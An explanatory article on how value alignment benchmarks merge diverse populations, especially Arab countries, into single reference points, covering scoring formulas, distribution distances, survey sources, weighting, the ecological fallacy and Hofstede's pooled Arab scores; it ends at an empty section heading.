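# Pooling diverse populations into one target group in value alignment benchmarks

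## What is a target group in a value alignment benchmark?

A value alignment benchmark compares a language model's answers to questions about values with people's answers. The questions cover religion, family duties, gender roles, trust in government and other matters where there is no fact to look up. The people who answer form the benchmark's target group, the population whose values its makers say they measure the model against, such as "Egyptians", "Arab countries" or "Europeans with a doctorate".

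A target group contains thousands or millions of people who disagree with one another, but a model usually gives one answer. Most benchmark makers therefore represent the whole group on each item with a single answer, called a reference point. It can be the mean answer, the most common answer, or an option that someone has marked as correct. Pooling means merging the answers of different populations into one reference point. Benchmark makers can instead keep the response distribution, the share of the group that chose each option.

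A high score means only that a model's answers are close to the target group's. Zahraei and Asgari (2025), in *I Am Aligned, But With Whom?*, introduced MENAValues, a benchmark for the Middle East and North Africa, and they warn that a model can score well on it by reproducing survey respondents' prejudices.

### From an interview to a score

Between November 2024 and August 2025, interviewers for the Doha Institute's *Arab Opinion Index 2024-25* asked people in 15 Arab countries whether they agreed that democracy, despite its shortcomings, is better than other systems. Averaged over the countries, 24% strongly agreed, 44% agreed, 14% disagreed and 6% strongly disagreed. The other 12% did not know or declined to answer.

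A researcher has to clean such figures before comparing a model with them. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, leave out everyone who gave no substantive answer. They also apply survey weights, which count some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population. Without the "don't know" group, responses to the democracy item split about 27%, 50%, 16% and 7%. If the options are numbered from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree), the mean is 2.02 and the most common choice is 2. Either the mean or the most common choice could serve as the reference point. Zahraei and Asgari use the weighted mean when the options form a scale and the majority answer when they are separate categories.

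Then the model answers the same question. Zahraei and Asgari put each question in three ways: plainly, with a persona prompt (an instruction to answer as an average Egyptian, say), and as a request to predict how an average Egyptian would respond. Suppose the model picks "disagree", which counts as 3. The common scoring formula is

score = 1 − |model's answer − reference point| ÷ (highest option − lowest option)

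and here it gives 1 − |3 − 2.02| ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.67. Had the model picked "agree", the score would be 0.99. Averaging over all the questions yields the pooled-mean score, the model's closeness to the group's average answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Zahraei and Asgari multiply it by 100, and the seven models they tested landed between about 66 and 76.

Other papers use the formula with small differences. *Aligned but Flattened* (Zhang, Xu and Zhang, 2026) divides by the number of options minus one, which is equivalent, and scores unordered questions 1 for a match and 0 for a miss. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (Wightman, Bied and De Bie, 2026) divides by the number of options. Opposite answers on a four-option item therefore score 0.25 instead of 0, so its scores are higher and not directly comparable with the others. Zahraei and Asgari's definition uses the highest and lowest values "across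 all questions". Read literally, in a benchmark that also contains ten-point scales, opposite answers on a four-point item would lower the score by only three ninths. It makes more sense to read the definition as using a separate range for each question.

### Comparing whole distributions

A researcher who keeps the response distribution needs a distribution from the model as well. The researcher can read the probability that the model assigns to each answer option, but many companies hide these probabilities, and Zahraei and Asgari could not obtain them for GPT-4o-mini or Gemini. The researcher can also ask the model the same question many times and count the answers. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which tabulates studies that test models against survey data, lists one that drew 1,000 answers per question from GPT-3.5 and compared their spread with that of answers from 65 nations.

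The Jensen-Shannon distance is a common measure of the gap between two distributions. It compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two, by calculating how many extra bits per answer, on average, it takes to record answers from that distribution using a code designed for the mixture instead of the true shares. The distance is the square root of the average of the two results. With base-2 logarithms, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

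On the democracy item, half of the respondents chose "agree". If a model puts all its probability on "agree", the mixture of the two distributions has 75% there and the remaining 25% spread over the other options. The respondents' distribution diverges from the mixture by about 0.21 bits, and the model's by 0.42. The average is 0.31, and its square root, 0.56, is the distance. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.44. The same answer scored 0.99 against the mean, because the mean doesn't show that half of the respondents chose something else.

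Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the answer options, so the result would still be 0.56 if that other half had all chosen "strongly disagree". For ordered questions, Wedgwood and colleagues therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many steps along the scale the answers would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the democracy item, that is 0.57 of a step per respondent, or 0.19 after dividing by the scale's range of 3.

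### GlobalOpinionQA

The best-known early benchmark that kept the distribution of human answers is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (2023). It has 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 2,203 from the Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. For each question and country, they recorded the share of respondents who chose each option. They then compared these shares with the probabilities a model gave the options, and measured similarity as 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance.

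By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Comparing full answer distributions also exposed errors that comparing only the top answers would have shown less clearly. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy mattered more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose it. Another asked about sex between unmarried adults. When the prompt asked how someone from Russia would answer, the model gave "morally unacceptable" a probability of 73.9% and "morally acceptable" 0.5%. About 31% and 42% of Russian respondents chose those answers.

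GlobalOpinionQA still merges everyone inside a country. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), the file holds the question, its options, its source and a list of percentages for each country. A user cannot separate Russia's Muslims from its Orthodox Christians, or the young from the old. In a footnote, Durmus and colleagues call the country average a simplifying assumption and say it is unclear what to do when people within a country dissent. Their formula also counts every respondent once, with no survey weights. Because the similarity score is an average over all questions, a country where the model does well on economics and badly on religion can get the same score as one where it is mediocre on both.

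### Where reference points come from

Large surveys supply most of the reference points in this literature, and four names recur.

- The World Values Survey is a global research project on people's beliefs and how they change. Its seventh wave reached 93,728 respondents in 64 countries between 2017 and 2022, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026). *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) puts the questionnaire at 259 questions, which interviewers ask in the native or dominant languages of each region.
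- The European Social Survey has run since 2002 and covers people aged 15 and over in private households. Its eleventh wave, from 2023 and 2024, has 50,116 respondents in 29 European countries and Israel.
- The Arab Opinion Index began in 2011. Its ninth and latest round consists of 40,130 face-to-face interviews.
- The questionnaire of the Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede yields a score for each country on six dimensions, such as individualism. Those scores describe countries and say nothing about how individuals vary.

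The choice of survey limits which populations the target group can include. The World Values Survey portion of MENAValues covers nine countries, including Iran and Turkey but none of the Gulf monarchies. The portion from the 2022 Arab Opinion Index covers 14 Arab countries, including Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Qatar.

Some benchmarks use statements written by experts or a language model as reference points instead of survey answers. *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences* (Liang, Orel et al., 2026) introduces such a dataset, ArabPref, for the 22 members of the Arab League. Its descriptions of behavior come from travel blogs, embassy advice and an existing collection called CultureBank, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrased them into pairs of preferred and discouraged behaviors. For the test data, two or three annotators per country checked whether each pair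 was right for that country, rejecting about 15% of the English candidates. The pairs then became multiple-choice questions in which the preferred behavior is the correct option. The reference point rests on a few people's judgment of what is normal, and there is no response distribution to show, for example, how many Tunisians would choose the "correct" Tunisian answer.

Other datasets collect preferences from annotators, who read two or more replies from a model and pick or rate them. The preferred reply becomes the reference point. Liang and colleagues describe two datasets of this kind. PRISM (2024) links each participant's ratings to their demographic characteristics and stated values, and its participants come from many countries. CARE (2025) collects judgments of culturally situated replies in several languages, including Arabic. In practice, the target group in such a dataset is whoever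 its makers recruited, though PRISM at least makes it possible to see who that was. ArabPref also contains preference pairs, but its preferences began as web text that annotators later checked.

### The levels at which pooling happens

Researchers can merge people into a target group at several levels, and they may have used different levels for two benchmarks whose target groups have the same name.

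A benchmark that targets individual people does not merge their answers before comparing them with the model's. Wightman and colleagues score a model against each respondent in the European Social Survey separately, then average the scores. The result is individual agreement, the average closeness of a model's answer to each person's own. On the democracy item, a model that answers "agree" has an individual agreement of 0.81 by the common formula, compared with 0.99 for closeness to the mean. Because each person has a separate score, Wightman and colleagues can average by country, income or religion without running the model again.

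A subgroup is a part of the target group whose members share a region, dialect, religion, class, age or similar trait. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models with 60 demographic groups in the United States. Wightman and colleagues found no earlier study that had measured alignment by subgroup across several countries. Studies have usually measured it by country, as GlobalOpinionQA does.

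A regional figure combines several countries, so it depends on how much weight each country gets. The Arab Opinion Index also asked whether the respondent's country was headed in the right direction. In the Gulf 86% said yes, in the Maghreb (Mauritania to Libya) 59%, in the Nile Valley (Egypt and Sudan) 52%, and in the Mashreq (Palestine, Lebanon, Jordan, Iraq and Syria) 39%. The published average for the Arab world, 57%, gives each of the 15 countries equal weight, so Kuwait counts as much as Egypt. The Doha Institute says it does this to keep populous countries from dominating. That choice is defensible, but it makes the 57% an average of countries, and the share of all people in those countries who would say yes could be quite different.

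Language is the widest level. When Wedgwood and colleagues ask a question in Arabic without naming a country, they compare the answer with those of everyone the World Values Survey interviewed in Arabic. When the prompt names Egypt, Jordan or Morocco, they compare it only with those of people interviewed in Arabic in that country. *Clash of Languages* (2026) instead combines country scores into a language score, weighting each country by its number of native speakers. Egypt, the most populous Arab country, therefore has much more weight in the Arabic score than in the Arab Opinion Index. Some researchers use a language to represent a single country. In one test in *Calibrated to Whom?* (2026), a model answers in Arabic and in English with no persona, and the difference between the two sets of answers represents the difference between Saudi Arabia and the United States on Hofstede's dimensions.

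### Modern Standard Arabic and the dialects

That shortcut is especially doubtful for Arabic. Liang and colleagues count more than 400 million speakers in 22 countries, but the variety they share is Modern Standard Arabic (MSA), the formal written language of newspapers, schoolbooks and official documents. Hardly anyone speaks it at home. Daily conversation happens in dialectal Arabic, the spoken varieties, which differ between and within countries. A Moroccan and an Iraqi who each keep to their own dialect may struggle to understand each other.

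Wikipedia's editions in Modern Standard Arabic, Egyptian Arabic and Moroccan Arabic give different accounts of who the Arabs are. *LLM Alignment for the Arabs* (2025) points out that the Egyptian edition's article on Arabs links the term to the Gulf and the Levant and excludes Egypt and the rest of North Africa.

Dataset makers mostly write in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Liang and colleagues compare four datasets built for Arabic culture, and only one, PALM, includes dialect. An MSA question reads the same in Rabat and Baghdad, so its wording doesn't tell a model whose answers its own will be compared with. Zahraei and Asgari found a similar pattern. Models gave distinct answers for different countries when prompted in English, but when prompted in the local languages, their answers for the Arabic-speaking countries formed one cluster, with Iran and Turkey outside it.

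## What errors does a single reference point hide?

The examples below use made-up groups to show how a single reference point can mislead. Unless noted otherwise, they apply the common scoring formula to a five-point item, whose range is 4.

### An average that nobody holds

Suppose half of a target group answers 1 on a five-point scale and the other half answers 5. The mean is 3, which nobody chose. A model that answers 3 gets a pooled-mean score of 1.0, and a model that answers 1 gets 0.5. Yet both have an individual agreement of 0.5, because the first model is two points away from everyone, while the second matches half of the group exactly and is four points away from the other half.

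*Justice After Identity* (2026) points out that a single moderate answer can conceal clusters of judgments that rest on incompatible values. McSweeney's critique of research on national cultures, *Fashion founded on a flaw* (2013), uses the example of a hung jury, which is undecided as a whole only because its members are firmly decided and disagree. A moderate answer may still be a sensible compromise for a model to offer a mixed audience, but a perfect score doesn't mean that the model's answer matches anyone's view.

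Individual agreement doesn't expose the split either, because every answer from 1 to 5 scores 0.5 on this item. A researcher needs the response distribution to see it.

Recent benchmarks still use country averages. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) matches each of ten prompts to a World Values Survey question and uses the country's mean answer, rescaled to 1–5, as the reference point. India's mean on a question about women's careers after marriage is 2.08 on that scale, so a reply that scores 3.9 for individualism counts as 1.82 too individualist. The mean would be 2.08 if nearly all Indians answered close to 2, but also if 73% answered 1 and 27% answered 5. *PLURAL* (2026) averages a model's ratings over 100 prompts for each of nine cultural dimensions. It then measures the distance to the country's score from GLOBE, a research project on national cultures and leadership.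 Each country has one score per dimension.

### The pooled-mean score is never the lower one

Call the model's answer m, the people's answers a₁, a₂ and so on, and their mean ā. Then

|m − ā| = |average of (m − aᵢ)| ≤ average of |m − aᵢ|

The second step is the triangle inequality. Answers above and below the model's offset each other on the left side, while every distance counts in full on the right. The pooled-mean score uses the distance on the left, and individual agreement uses the distance on the right. Both scores divide their distance by the same range and subtract the result from 1, so the pooled-mean score is always at least as high as individual agreement. This also holds with survey weights, provided both sides use the same ones.

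The pooled-mean score and individual agreement are equal when no two respondents fall on opposite sides of the model's answer. On the Arab Opinion Index's democracy item, a model that answers "strongly agree" gets 0.66 by either measure, because no respondent can be more favourable than that. A model that answers "agree" has respondents on both sides, so its pooled-mean score of 0.99 exceeds its individual agreement of 0.81. Pooling therefore overstates how closely a model agrees with individuals when its answer is in the middle of the group's.

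Individual agreement also has a drawback, because its highest possible score depends on how much people disagree. On the evenly split item, no answer can score above 0.5. Wightman and colleagues tested ten models on European respondents, and the models' average scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.745. Some of the shortfall from 1 comes from Europeans' disagreements with one another, but it's impossible to tell how much from the averages alone.

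With squared distances, the gap has an exact size:

average of (m − aᵢ)² = (m − ā)² + variance

This follows from writing m − aᵢ as (m − ā) + (ā − aᵢ), squaring it, and averaging over people. The cross term drops out because the average of ā − aᵢ is zero. That leaves (m − ā)² plus the average squared distance of people from their own mean, which is the within-group variance. On the split item, everyone is two steps from the mean, so the variance is 4. The model that answers 3 has an average squared error of 0 + 4 = 4, and the model that answers 1 has 4 + 4 = 8. A benchmark that uses only the mean would give their errors as 0 and 4.

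If the group consists of subgroups, the variance splits again:

total variance = average variance within the subgroups + variance between the subgroups' means

Larger subgroups have more weight in both terms. The three cases below each have two subgroups of equal size, A and B. In every case, the pooled mean is 3 and half of all responses are 1s and half are 5s.

| How the subgroups answer | Within | Between | Total |
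|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in A answers 1, everyone in B answers 5 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| In A, 75% answer 1 and 25% answer 5; in B, the reverse | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| In both, half answer 1 and half answer 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Separate reference points for A and B would account for all of the disagreement in the top row, a quarter of it in the middle row and none in the bottom row. If A and B are countries, replacing a regional average with national ones accounts only for the disagreement in the "between" column. That disagreement can be a small share of the total. McSweeney quotes Hofstede's estimate that nationality accounted for 4.2% of the variance in his data.

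### Rankings can reverse

The common formula inflates some models' scores more than others', so a better model can score lower than a worse one. In the next example, subgroups A and B are again equal in size, and everyone within a subgroup gives the same answers to three items.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Score with A | Score with B | Score against pooled means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
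| Subgroup A | 1 | 5 | 3 | | | |
| Subgroup B | 5 | 1 | 3 | | | |
| Pooled mean | 3 | 3 | 3 | | | |
| Model P | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Model Q | 3 | 3 | 4 | 0.583 | 0.583 | 0.917 |

Model P is closer than Model Q to every person, but a pooled benchmark scores Q much higher. P matches each person exactly on two of the three items, while Q matches no one on any item. Q's high score comes from the first two items, where its answer of 3 is halfway between the answers of two camps.

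The reversal depends on measuring plain distance. With squared distance, P's average error is 5.33 with either subgroup and Q's is 3, so Q scores better with or without pooling. The variance term in squared error is the same for every model, so leaving it out can't change their order. But squaring treats a miss of four steps as sixteen times as bad as a miss of one. Someone who would rather have an assistant that flatly contradicts them on one question than one that is slightly off on all three should not accept that weighting.

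*An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025) found that all the models it tested drifted toward a moderate "global average" culture, whatever country they were told to represent and whatever language the prompt was in. Models therefore looked better aligned with countries close to that average, without any skill at representing them. The study introduces a "deviation ratio", which compares how far a model's answers are from the global average with how far they are from the country's true scores. This makes comparisons between countries fairer, but it doesn't correct for averaging within a country, because each country still has one true score per dimension.

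### Weights decide whose average it is

A regional average can weight countries equally, as the Arab Opinion Index does, or by population. In a hypothetical region of three countries with 90, 6 and 4 million people and mean answers of 4, 2 and 1, weighting by population gives a regional mean of 3.76, and weighting the countries equally gives 2.33. A model that answers 4 scores 0.94 against the population-weighted mean and 0.58 against the equal-weighted one. A model that answers 2 scores 0.56 and 0.92, so which model ranks as better aligned with the region depends on the weights.

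When countries are weighted by population, the largest one practically sets the target. If everyone in the two smaller countries switched their answer to 5, the regional mean would rise by only 0.34. Equal weights, however, make each resident of the smallest country count 22.5 times as much as each resident of the largest.

A researcher who merges the raw interviews without weights also makes a choice, perhaps without noticing. If the survey interviewed 1,000 people in each of the two larger countries and 3,000 in the smallest, the regional mean would be 1.8, which reflects the sample sizes as much as the respondents' values.

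Weighting countries by population suits a question about the average person in the region, while weighting them equally suits a question about the average country. The two means differ only to the extent that respondents in large countries answer differently from those in small ones, so computing both shows whether the choice matters.

### From the group to the person

Even a carefully weighted mean describes a group. Inferring a particular member's views from it is an error called the ecological fallacy, a name that comes from statisticians' use of "ecological" for data about areas and groups.

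Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration, using data from the 1930 US census. Among people aged ten and over, 9.9% of the foreign-born were illiterate, compared with 3.1% of the native-born. The correlation between foreign birth and illiteracy was 0.118 across individuals, but −0.526 across states and −0.619 across nine large regions, meaning that places with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy. Anyone with only the state or regional figures would have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more literate than the native-born.

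Robinson explains that group percentages don't determine how often two traits occur together in individuals. A state's shares of immigrants and illiterate people are compatible with many different numbers of illiterate immigrants. Weighting by population doesn't solve this. The correlation between being Black and being illiterate across the nine regions was 0.944 without population weights and 0.946 with them, but 0.203 across individuals.

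Attitudes can also correlate one way across nations and the opposite way among individuals. *Mind the level* (2014), a critique of two psychology papers, cites a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across nations. Among individuals, the relationship is positive. A developer who used the national figures to predict a devout user's life satisfaction would get the direction wrong.

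The researchers who produce national culture scores warn against applying them to individuals. McSweeney quotes Minkov and Hofstede's statement that Hofstede's dimensions are "meaningless as descriptors of individuals", and notes that the GLOBE researchers give a similar warning. Venaik and Brewer (2013), in *Critical issues in the Hofstede and GLOBE national culture models*, advise against using either set of scores to infer the preferences of individuals or organizations. The same limit applies to value alignment benchmarks. The 1.82 in the Indian example is a distance from a national average, so it is not evidence that the reply would be too individualist for any particular Indian.

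### Majority answers erase minorities

If a question's options have no order, as when people choose the institution they trust most, the usual reference point is the most common answer. With two options, this can ignore the answers of just under half the group. With four, it can ignore just under three quarters, because the most common answer may have barely over a quarter of the group's support. A model whose answer matches that of 49% of the group can score zero, the same as a model whose answer matches that of 1%.

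*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of how people label data for AI systems, describes the same problem with majority votes among annotators. Majority voting treats disagreement as noise, even on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. In one experiment that the review covers, changing the panel of annotators changed 14% of the toxicity verdicts.

A milder rule scores each answer by the share of respondents who chose it, so an answer chosen by 49% earns 0.49. KorNAT, a benchmark of Korean social values, uses this rule, and *Towards A Cultural Intelligence and Values Inferences Quality Benchmark for Community Values* (2025) adopts it. The latter also treats an average above 0.5 as alignment with the community's majority, but a model can pass that threshold while opposing the majority on most items. For example, a model that sides with a 95% majority on one item and with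 30% minorities on two others averages 0.52. Conversely, where opinion is spread over four options, a model could pick the most common answer every time and average 0.3. The paper's plan to calculate the highest possible score for comparison would address this second case.

In *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment*, Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) examined whether 105 benchmarks focus on a group's majority or take account of its diversity. They classified 97.1% as majority-focused.

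### NaVAB and the removal of conflicting statements

In most of these benchmarks, minority views at least remain in the underlying survey data. *Benchmarking Multi-National Value Alignment for Large Language Models* (Ju, Shi and colleagues, 2025) introduces NaVAB, a benchmark for China, the United States, the United Kingdom, France and Germany that filters out conflicting views before the test is built.

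Ju and colleagues collected millions of news articles from outlets such as People's Daily, CNN, the New York Times and the BBC, assuming that published content follows the values of the outlet's country. They had GPT-4 extract value statements from them. Some statements from the same country contradicted one another, which they call "inconsistent with the expectation of value coherence", so they added a step called Conflict Reduction.

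The step arranges the articles as nodes in a network. Each value statement links the articles that express it, and other links join articles that cover similar topics, come from nearby places, or quote people from related organizations. In each of five rounds, an algorithm searches for loops of five links that contain conflicting statements, estimates the news source's dominant stance, and deletes links that deviate significantly from it. Shi, Ju and colleagues (2025) specify in the preprint that the deleted links are the value statements themselves.

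This filtering step removes individual statements that depart from what their source mostly publishes. If most of a newspaper's statements favour legal abortion and a few oppose it, the filter may delete the few, and with them the evidence of domestic disagreement. This applies even to opinions that the newspaper only quotes, because statements are sorted into quoted ones and the outlet's own after the filtering. Ju and colleagues later found that models scored about the same on both kinds of statement and inferred that individuals' values largely match those of the official media, but the filter may have produced some of that match.

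For each surviving statement, GPT-4 writes a question and a reversed statement, and the model is marked correct if it prefers the original. The reversed statement can match the minority view that was deleted, so a model that agrees with that view would lose the point.

Ju and colleagues don't report how many statements were deleted or give a threshold for "significantly", so the amount of disagreement lost is unknown. Some dissent probably survives, either because it doesn't form a five-link loop or because two outlets in the same country have different dominant stances.

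The check on the filter provides little evidence of whether it worked. For each country, student reviewers compared 100 statements that had passed the filter with one verified statement, for example that a Minnesota congresswoman wanted to restrict abortion. About 1% agreed with the verified statement, none conflicted with it, and nearly all the rest were about something else, such as the lack of Black dolls in toy shops. With so few relevant statements, the reviewers would probably have found no conflicts even if the filter had done nothing.

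Ju and colleagues also report that a small Llama model scored about two percentage points higher with the filter. With or without it, the model's multiple-choice scores were between 0.47 and 0.52, close to the 0.5 expected from random guessing. A higher score would also be weak evidence for the filter, since removing contested statements could make the test easier. Ju and colleagues acknowledge the risk of suppressing minority perspectives, and suggest presenting left-leaning, right-leaning and centrist views side by side.

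NaVAB also pools text from different periods. Majstorovic, in *Public Domain Newspapers (German)*, describes the German source as 13 billion words of scanned text from historical newspapers, while the New York Times articles come from a file labelled 2000 to 2007. Models generally scored lowest on Germany, which Ju and colleagues suggest may be due to the languages in the models' training data. The age of the newspapers is at least as plausible an explanation, and it makes the German score a poor guide to the values of Germans today.

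### When pooling does no harm

Pooling is harmless when people nearly agree. By the triangle inequality, the pooled-mean score can exceed individual agreement by at most the group's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) divided by the range of the scale. On a five-point item with a standard deviation of 0.4, that is at most 0.1. On the evenly split item, the standard deviation is 2, so the limit is 0.5, and the model that answers 3 reaches it.

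Researchers have to check how much people disagree on each question. *DVMap* (2026) measured disagreement among Americans in the World Values Survey using entropy, which is zero when everyone gives the same answer and rises as answers spread more evenly over the options. Nearly half of the questions had an entropy above 1.0, which the paper treats as a sign of widespread disagreement. This threshold is rough, because a ten-point question can pass it even when all answers fall on three neighbouring options, but it is still not safe to assume near-agreement by default.

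A mean is also the right reference point for questions about the mean alone, such as whether a model can predict Jordan's average answer or whether a new version comes closer to that average than the old one did. The spread of opinion among Jordanians doesn't affect either result.

Group averages can also carry information that individual answers lack. Harvard Medical School describes a reanalysis of Robinson's data in which S. V. Subramanian, Nancy Krieger and colleagues found that individual correlations were not enough to explain individual outcomes, because people's surroundings also matter. A country's average attitude to divorce is part of the surroundings of everyone who lives there, including people who don't share it. A benchmark can reasonably test whether a model can report that average accurately, as long as its makers don't present the result as a measure of the model's agreement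 with the country's people.

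## Where did the single "Arab countries" score come from?

AI researchers sometimes measure a model against "Arab countries" using scores from a staff survey at IBM. The company surveyed employees in more than 70 countries between 1967 and 1973, according to the *Frequently asked questions* page of The Culture Factor, the consultancy formerly called Hofstede Insights. Geert Hofstede used the answers to score national cultures.

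The Arab respondents were 141 people in Egypt, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Libya, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. IBM surveyed 79 of them between 1967 and 1969 and the other 62 between 1971 and 1973. That is about 20 per country, but Hofstede later advised other researchers to aim for 50. In a 2013 article, *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies*, Hofstede explained that the country samples were too small to use in the 1980 book *Culture's Consequences*. Later publications combined the seven countries into one Arabic-speaking region.

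The regional score can't be separated into country scores, because IBM erased the raw data and destroyed the printouts. Only the figures for the whole region survived, according to *Reclaiming the heterogeneity of the Arab States* (Almutairi, Heller and Yen, 2021). *Investigation into the Effect of National Culture on the Diffusion of Innovations* (Al Mutairi, 2016), the doctoral thesis behind that paper, reports that Hofstede also argued that the region was more or less homogeneous in 1967, which can't be checked without the raw data. Neither publication gives the number of respondents from each country, so a reader can't tell whether the score reflects mostly Egyptian or mostly Lebanese respondents.

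Hofstede's article gives the region's scores on four dimensions, on a scale from roughly 0 to 100, and its rank among 53 countries and regions.

- Power distance is the extent to which people with little power expect and accept that power is unequal. The Arab score is 80, the seventh highest.
- Individualism is high where people look after themselves and their immediate family, and low where they belong to close groups that protect them in exchange for loyalty. The Arab score is 38, in the middle of the list.
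- Masculinity is high where gender roles are distinct, with men supposed to be assertive and women modest. The Arab score is 52, slightly above the middle.
- Uncertainty avoidance is the extent to which people feel threatened by ambiguous or unknown situations. The Arab score is 68, also in the middle.

Hofstede later added two dimensions that the Arab part of the IBM survey didn't cover. Long-term orientation contrasts thrift and persistence with tradition and stability, and indulgence contrasts enjoying life with restraining one's desires.

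### Apples and oranges

In 2006, Fischer and Al-Issa gave an Arabic version of Hofstede's questionnaire to 329 students at the University of Sharjah in the UAE, who came from seven Arab societies. The students' average scores differed from the old regional ones. Fischer and Al-Issa published the results in 2012 as "In for a surprise".

Hofstede replied that matching scores would have been the real surprise, because the two researchers were comparing scores from very different samples. National scores are comparable only if the samples are matched, meaning that the respondents are similar in every measurable respect except nationality. The IBM samples came close, since the respondents had the same employer and similar occupations. Students in 2006 differed from IBM staff around 1970 in age, occupation and generation, and any of these could explain a gap in scores. Hofstede therefore didn't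 expect new studies to reproduce the old scores, but said they usually reproduce the differences between countries.

The objection is sound, and it applies equally to comparing a language model's score with a published one, because a model has no age, occupation or generation to match.

Hofstede, who created the pooled score, accepted Fischer and Al-Issa's comparison of the seven Arab groups with one another as "more or less valid". The groups had between 24 and 89 students each, and some of the differences between them were significant. Syrians scored highest on power distance and Egyptians lowest, while Egyptians scored highest on uncertainty avoidance and Lebanese lowest.

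### Seven countries, seven scores

Almutairi and colleagues resurveyed the seven Arab countries from the IBM survey with Hofstede's 2013 questionnaire. Two agencies translated it into Modern Standard Arabic and back, and Hofstede checked the result. Lecturers in each country handed it out in their classrooms. The 1,400 copies yielded 775 usable responses, ranging from 90 in the UAE to 130 in Egypt.

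| | Pooled IBM score | Kuwait | Saudi Arabia | UAE | Lebanon | Iraq | Egypt | Libya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | 80 | 73 | 72 | 74 | 62 | 97 | 80 | 103 |
| Individualism | 38 | 39 | 48 | 36 | 43 | 31 | 37 | 35 |
| Masculinity | 52 | 45 | 43 | 52 | 48 | 53 | 55 | 66 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | 68 | 70 | 64 | 66 | 57 | 96 | 55 | 67 |
| Long-term orientation | none | 19 | 27 | 22 | 22 | 12 | 42 | 15 |
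| Indulgence | none | 29 | 14 | 22 | 10 | 23 | −2 | 74 |

Lebanon and Libya are 41 points apart on power distance, slightly more than the 40-point gap between the pooled Arab score and the United States. The seven countries are much closer on individualism, where the largest difference is 17 points.

To see how much these numbers can support, it helps to know how the questionnaire produces them. Each dimension uses four questions with answers from 1 to 5. For power distance, the formula is

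score = 35 × (m₇ − m₂) + 25 × (m₂₀ − m₂₃) + C

where m₇ is the group's mean answer to question 7, and so on. Questions 7 and 2 ask how important it is to be consulted by one's boss and to have a boss one can respect. Question 20 asks how often subordinates are afraid to contradict their boss, and question 23 whether organizations should avoid giving anyone two bosses. If the mean answer to question 7 rises by half a point, the score rises by 17.5, enough to move Kuwait from 73 to 90. Sampling error in a single question can therefore matter a great deal, and the published table has no margins of error.

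C is a constant that shifts every country's score by the same amount, so that new results line up with Hofstede's older data. Researchers normally calculate it from a country that appears in both datasets. There was no such country here, so Hofstede suggested using the average of the seven as a "hypothetical base country", as Al Mutairi explains. On the original four dimensions, the new scores therefore have the same average as the old pooled score, apart from rounding. For the two newer dimensions, C was based on the average of Hofstede's existing scores for Egypt, Iraq and Saudi Arabia.

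Because of this anchoring, the study can show how the seven countries differ but not whether the region as a whole has changed. Almutairi and colleagues nevertheless say that power distance has decreased in the Gulf states and Lebanon, and suggest contact with Western countries as a cause. But with the average fixed at 80 and Iraq and Libya well above it, some of the other countries had to score below 80 whether or not power distance had changed.

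The choice of respondents is another limitation. All were university students, and the researchers excluded anyone who had ever had a job, even part-time. This made the samples more alike, but it meant asking people about bosses and working conditions they had never experienced. The samples still differed in gender balance, with men making up 66% of the Iraqi sample and 36% of the Saudi one. Hofstede had warned that women score lower on masculinity on average, so Saudi Arabia's score of 43, the lowest of the seven, may partly reflect the larger share of women in its sample. The Libyan students answered during their country's transition from dictatorship, and Almutairi and colleagues suspect that the optimism of that moment explains their unusually high score of 74 on indulgence.

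The paper's high reliability figures aren't very reassuring. Its measure, Cronbach's alpha, is high when answers to a dimension's questions rise and fall together. But the formula subtracts the answers to some questions from the answers to others. If countries with high answers to question 7 also have high answers to question 2, most of what the two sets of answers have in common cancels out, and chance has more influence on what remains. Al Mutairi found that answers to all 24 questions moved together across the seven countries, whichever dimension they belonged to, possibly because students in some countries simply tick higher numbers. The thesis calls the statistical results "rather suspect" because they cover only seven countries.

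The Sharjah survey provides a better check, because four countries appear in both studies. In both, Egyptians score higher on masculinity than Lebanese, and Lebanese score higher on individualism than Emiratis. But on power distance, Egypt was the lowest of all seven groups in Sharjah and is the highest of the four shared countries in the newer study. On uncertainty avoidance, it went from highest to lowest. These reversals may have occurred because Egyptians who study in the UAE differ from those who study at home, because the 2011 uprisings fell between the surveys, or because some of the Sharjah groups were tiny. Of the original four dimensions, these are the two where the newer study finds the largest gaps between countries, and on both the differences failed to replicate. The seven countries probably do differ, but their individual scores are not reliable enough to use as reference points.

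### Two sets of official-looking numbers

The Culture Factor updated its scores for several Arab countries in May 2022, based on a journal article. Geert Hofstede's *Dimension data matrix*, a download page for researchers, still offers the data from the 2010 edition of his book *Cultures and Organizations*. A benchmark maker's "Arab" reference point can therefore depend on which website they use.

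Both sites warn against overinterpreting the scores. The data page advises taking dimension scores "with a grain of salt", and The Culture Factor says, "Without comparison, a country score is meaningless."

### The Cultural Alignment Test

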